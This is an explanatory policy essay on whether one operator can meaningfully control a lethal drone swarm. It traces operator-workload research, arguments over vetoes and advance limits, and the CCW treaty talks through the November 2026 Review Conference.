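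A more recent study looked only at the task of keeping track of drones. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of simulated swarms with 4 to 24 drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the volunteers had to report its colour and rate their mental workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell when the swarm grew by eight and improved when it shrank by eight. Some volunteers described feeling stressed or panicked when many more drones appeared.

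Real swarms change size as drones crash or join, so an operator who copes with twelve drones may do worse when eight more arrive. Still, the volunteers were not trained operators, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledged that software could do most of this monitoring. They also thought it impractical to set a single limit on the swarm size people can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

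Neither study tested whether people can correctly approve or reject strikes at a given pace. A direct test would show trained operators realistic scenes, some with civilians close to the target, and count the wrong approvals as the time for each decision shrank. Without one, the claim that one person cannot keep up is based on arithmetic and research on automation bias. The claim is fairly convincing at 15 seconds a strike in a busy town but would not be at five minutes a strike, and nobody has shown where between the two the judgements become unreliable.

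### Whether a veto or advance limits can fill the gap

In its May 2025 statement, Human Rights Watch agreed that "absolute human control is not required" but questioned two common substitutes, kill switches and limits set in advance. It said a kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has enough time to use it. The control that limits give depends on their quality and on how long before the attack they were set. Human Rights Watch wanted control "at the time of attack, not long before", because the expected harm to civilians can change quickly.

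In *Military and killer robots*, Stop Killer Robots also doubts that operators with a veto could understand the situation well enough to intervene, given the speed of the machines and the amount of data.

The objection to a veto is persuasive because strikes go ahead unless the operator stops them, so an overloaded operator lets through strikes that nobody has judged. If every strike needed approval instead, an overloaded operator would slow the swarm down. In the town, the operator with a veto would have to spot the one truck beside a bus while 19 other strikes were under way.

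The order to stop may also arrive late or have the wrong effect. Verbruggen reported that signals between operators and swarms take longer to arrive than in other systems, and that a swarm may need considerable time to carry out a command. Operators sometimes do better to wait, because repeatedly telling a partly scattered swarm to regroup, for instance, may break it up further. Some researchers doubted that an operator could always abort the mission of a swarm that was behaving dangerously.

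Limits set in advance are harder to dismiss as a form of control. Verbruggen compared two American air defence systems. Commanders of the naval system Aegis write rules for each new mission, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose among modes that its designers programmed. Rules written for one mission can reflect what the commander knows about the place and time. Verbruggen expected most military swarms to work from "playbooks" of ready-made tactics, which are closer to the Patriot model.

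In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch itself urged governments to keep draft wording on limits, such as limits on the number of engagements. The two statements are compatible if limits reduce what a person has to judge without replacing the judgement. But "not long before" is vague, since ten minutes may be too long for a truck in traffic but insignificant for a bunker in a desert.

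Limits on time, place and targets also reduce unpredictability. A swarm confined to one field and one battery may still take a route or send drones that its operator did not expect, but it is much less likely to hit something unexpected. If the limits hold, this weakens Article 36's worry about emergent behaviour in the simplest cases. Kayser and Pletsch would still prohibit swarms whose emergent behaviour stays unpredictable under such limits.

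### Swarms that fight other swarms

Some military thinkers accept that nobody could judge every engagement in time, and conclude that people should stop trying to. In 2021 General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, asked whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions about which drones in an attacking swarm to engage, and whether a human needed to be in the loop. Article 36's bulletin quotes Paul Scharre's view that commanders will have to control swarms "at the mission level" and delegate many tasks. He also proposed ways to keep people involved, including enough operators for each swarm, better interfaces, and training in how swarms behave.

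The objection is strongest for defence against incoming drones, where the defender has only seconds to respond and the targets are machines in the air. Article 36 accepted in its 2024 submission that existing anti-missile systems can be under meaningful human control, and a defensive swarm that attacked only incoming drones could perhaps qualify too. The objection is therefore stronger against Human Rights Watch's older demand that a commander choose the moment when a weapon fires than against Article 36's position.

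It does little for the swarm in the town, where the trucks will usually still be within reach half an hour later. Stop Killer Robots also considers the speed itself dangerous because faster weapons on each side could make a conflict escalate out of control.

Jamming is a more serious difficulty, because an operator cannot approve a strike when the radio link is down. Armies are interested in decentralised swarms partly because they need less contact with the operator. The groups' argument implies that a swarm that lost its link would have to hold fire unless someone had judged the target shortly before, so an enemy with good jammers could stop most of its attacks. Stop Killer Robots acknowledges that supporters of autonomous weapons value the weapons' ability to work without secure communications, and replies that the dangers far outweigh such advantages. It does not estimate how much an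 army would lose by holding fire.

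## The treaty rules the campaign seeks and what governments have agreed

No treaty yet requires armies to make their drone swarms hold fire when operators lose contact. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes a treaty that would impose two bans and regulate the autonomous weapons systems that remain legal.

The first ban would cover systems that do not allow for meaningful human control. The campaign's examples are weapons whose location or duration of operation cannot be limited, and weapons whose mission parameters, such as area or target type, could change during an operation without human approval. The second ban would cover systems that use sensors to target people, even if a human controls them. All other systems would come under "positive obligations", which would require users to understand the weapon and the specific context well enough to predict the weapon's effects. Between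 them, Article 36 and Human Rights Watch would add limits on area, duration, types of target and number of engagements.

### What the rules would do to one operator's swarm

None of these rules limits how many drones one person may control. The ban on targeting people would forbid a swarm that targets soldiers on foot, whether it has one operator or twenty. It would presumably permit a swarm that targets military trucks, because the sensors are matching a vehicle, even though the drivers would die too.

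The other ban would forbid a swarm that could widen its own search area or switch from trucks to cars. It would probably not forbid one that only assigns approved targets to its drones, since that changes neither the area nor the type of target. Small drones also easily meet the condition on duration, because their batteries soon run out. A swarm with fixed settings that attacks only vehicles could therefore fall outside both bans, and the remaining rules would have to constrain it.

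Those rules would hardly affect an attack on a single artillery battery in an empty field, because an operator can draw a tight boundary around the guns and knows roughly how many strikes the attack needs. But the rules would shrink or slow an attack on 20 trucks scattered across a town. If the swarm could make only five engagements per approval, for example, the operator would have to approve the mission in four stages. Even then, a cap on engagements does not guarantee careful judgement, since all five strikes in a stage could come within seconds of each other.

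The duty to understand the context is closest to the argument about operator capacity, but a commander could claim that the "specific context" is the whole town. To rule that out, the treaty would need to apply the duty to each attack.

### How the CCW draft came to speak of judgement and control

In 2023 the parties to the CCW gave their Group of Governmental Experts three years to formulate by consensus elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), "without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024. He later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

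The draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", looks like a product of that method. It combines "judgement", which the United States and Israel preferred, with the campaign's "control", and lets the amount of each depend on circumstances. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) recorded that delegates were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025.

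The chair then moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the section on obligations specific to these weapons. Acheson (2026) reported the chair's explanation in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The move helped the campaign a little by making human control look like a matter for new rules.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, states that human judgement and control is "needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. The campaign also wants human control for ethical reasons that would remain even if a machine complied perfectly with the law. The draft does not ban weapons that lack human control, a gap that one participant raised in January.

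The draft contains most of the limits the campaign wants. States "should" restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. But the draft presents these as limits on "the scale of the operation", not on individual attacks, so a single approval could still cover a whole day's strikes, as Moyes feared.

The draft also recommends restricting the weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would exclude soldiers as targets, but it is only a recommendation. Stop Killer Robots still complained in August 2026 that states had not addressed weapons that target people. The draft does not mention swarms or how many weapons one person may direct. The provisions closest to these issues call for states to mitigate automation bias and provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

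Stop Killer Robots commented on both provisions in *Box IV* (March 2026), a statement on the draft's section about testing, reviews and training. The group welcomed the reference to automation bias and asked states to discuss when the risk arises and how to prevent it. It also wanted the section's recommendations to become the basis for legal rules. It warned that "realistic simulations" can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. If that is right, an army could not rely on simulation to approve a swarm for use if its drones adapt to one another.

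In its statement on Box V, which deals with accountability, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. It supported better interfaces and training because they help users understand what a system does. But an operator who understands a swarm well may still have too little time to judge its strikes.

### The text adopted in September 2026

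The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Human Rights Watch also says the text lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

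Two further omissions from the report are directly relevant to swarms. Brazil complained that the report no longer recognised the prohibition of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Norway regretted that it did not require human authorisation for material changes to mission and target parameters. The campaign's first ban is meant to stop such changes.

The chair had already dropped a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

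When delegates discussed the report the following week, they spoke of "control and human judgment", so the qualifier "context-appropriate" had apparently been dropped. Italy noted that people could exercise this control directly or indirectly, which might include setting limits in advance. Neither the chair nor the governments that spoke mentioned swarms or an operator's capacity, and none said that the limit on the number of engagements remained. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the report mostly restated general principles and lacked the operational guidance that developers and users need.

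The definition may matter more for swarms. Which weapons the text covers depends partly on the phrase "a specific group of targets". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the adoption that the group understood this to mean a group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If the attackers specify only a class of targets and the system finds the members, the text covers the system.

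On this reading, a swarm built only to attack a formation that its operator has identified might fall outside the text. That seems reasonable for the artillery battery. But 20 scattered trucks on a list that an operator approved an hour earlier might also count as a specific group, even though each truck's surroundings could have changed since. The chair added that coverage depends on what a system is capable of doing, so a swarm that can also search for trucks by itself would probably still be covered.

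Türkiye said it did not read the references to control and human judgement as creating new legal standards or requiring constant direct control. The text's general wording leaves room for Türkiye's interpretation.

### Does existing law suffice?

Russia told the Preparatory Committee that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. It also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026, the United States also holds that existing law is enough. In September the American delegation wanted more work on how the existing rules apply, and said this would almost certainly take several years.

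This argument is sound for the clearest cases. If an operator sends a swarm against civilians, or launches one without any idea what it will hit, the attack is already unlawful. Existing law is much less clear about the trucks in the town, because experts disagree about how precisely an attacker must foresee each strike. Austria argued that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

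In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots warned that a debate focused on legal compliance could neglect the wider importance of human control, and it insisted on a ban on systems that target people. Existing law contains no such ban, since soldiers are generally lawful targets. Someone who accepts the campaign's argument from dignity therefore has a reason to want new law even if every existing rule is clear.

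Neither reply shows that a new treaty would solve the problem of a single operator overseeing many drones. A binding treaty that required only "control and human judgement" would let armies decide how many strikes one judgement may cover, much as they do now.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW Review Conference opened on 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November, after an all-night session. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty, to be completed within a year. More than 100 states were pressing for a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

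The counts of supporters measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that favoured a binding instrument in principle, including some that are not parties to the CCW. By September, 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, had backed moving to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a further count halfway through the conference. All these figures are consistent with majority support, but the CCW requires consensus.

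Politico's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia used that requirement to block formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other governments continued the talks informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Israel, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also named Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the outcome.

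The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument but left its legal force undecided. A group of governmental experts will report back in 2028. This goes slightly further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but any party can still prevent the result from becoming binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

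Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign had already judged in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the need for consensus made a negotiating mandate unlikely.

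### Negotiating somewhere else

On the day the talks ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum. Human Rights Watch had already outlined alternative routes to a treaty in 2022, Common Dreams (2022) reported. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots wrote that the choice of forum mattered less than starting negotiations.

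One route would keep the link to the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (65 of the 128) agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state. The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough if they all supported this procedure, but supporting it is a bigger step than endorsing negotiations in general. The campaign explains how a majority can convene the conference but not how the conference would adopt a protocol, and a dispute over consensus could return at that point.

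The UN General Assembly could instead start negotiations by majority vote, so no single government could veto them. A group of willing governments could also set up its own process, as governments did for the 1997 landmine treaty.

Several governments oppose leaving the CCW. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September that work in several forums could deepen divisions. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. Stop Killer Robots had already argued that states which still value international law should go ahead without the others.

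Singapore's objection is serious for swarms because a treaty without Russia or the United States would not bind the operators of those countries' drones. But the states that joined could adopt both of the campaign's bans and require a human judgement for each attack. Russia and the United States would be unlikely to accept the bans or the requirement in a text that needs their consent.
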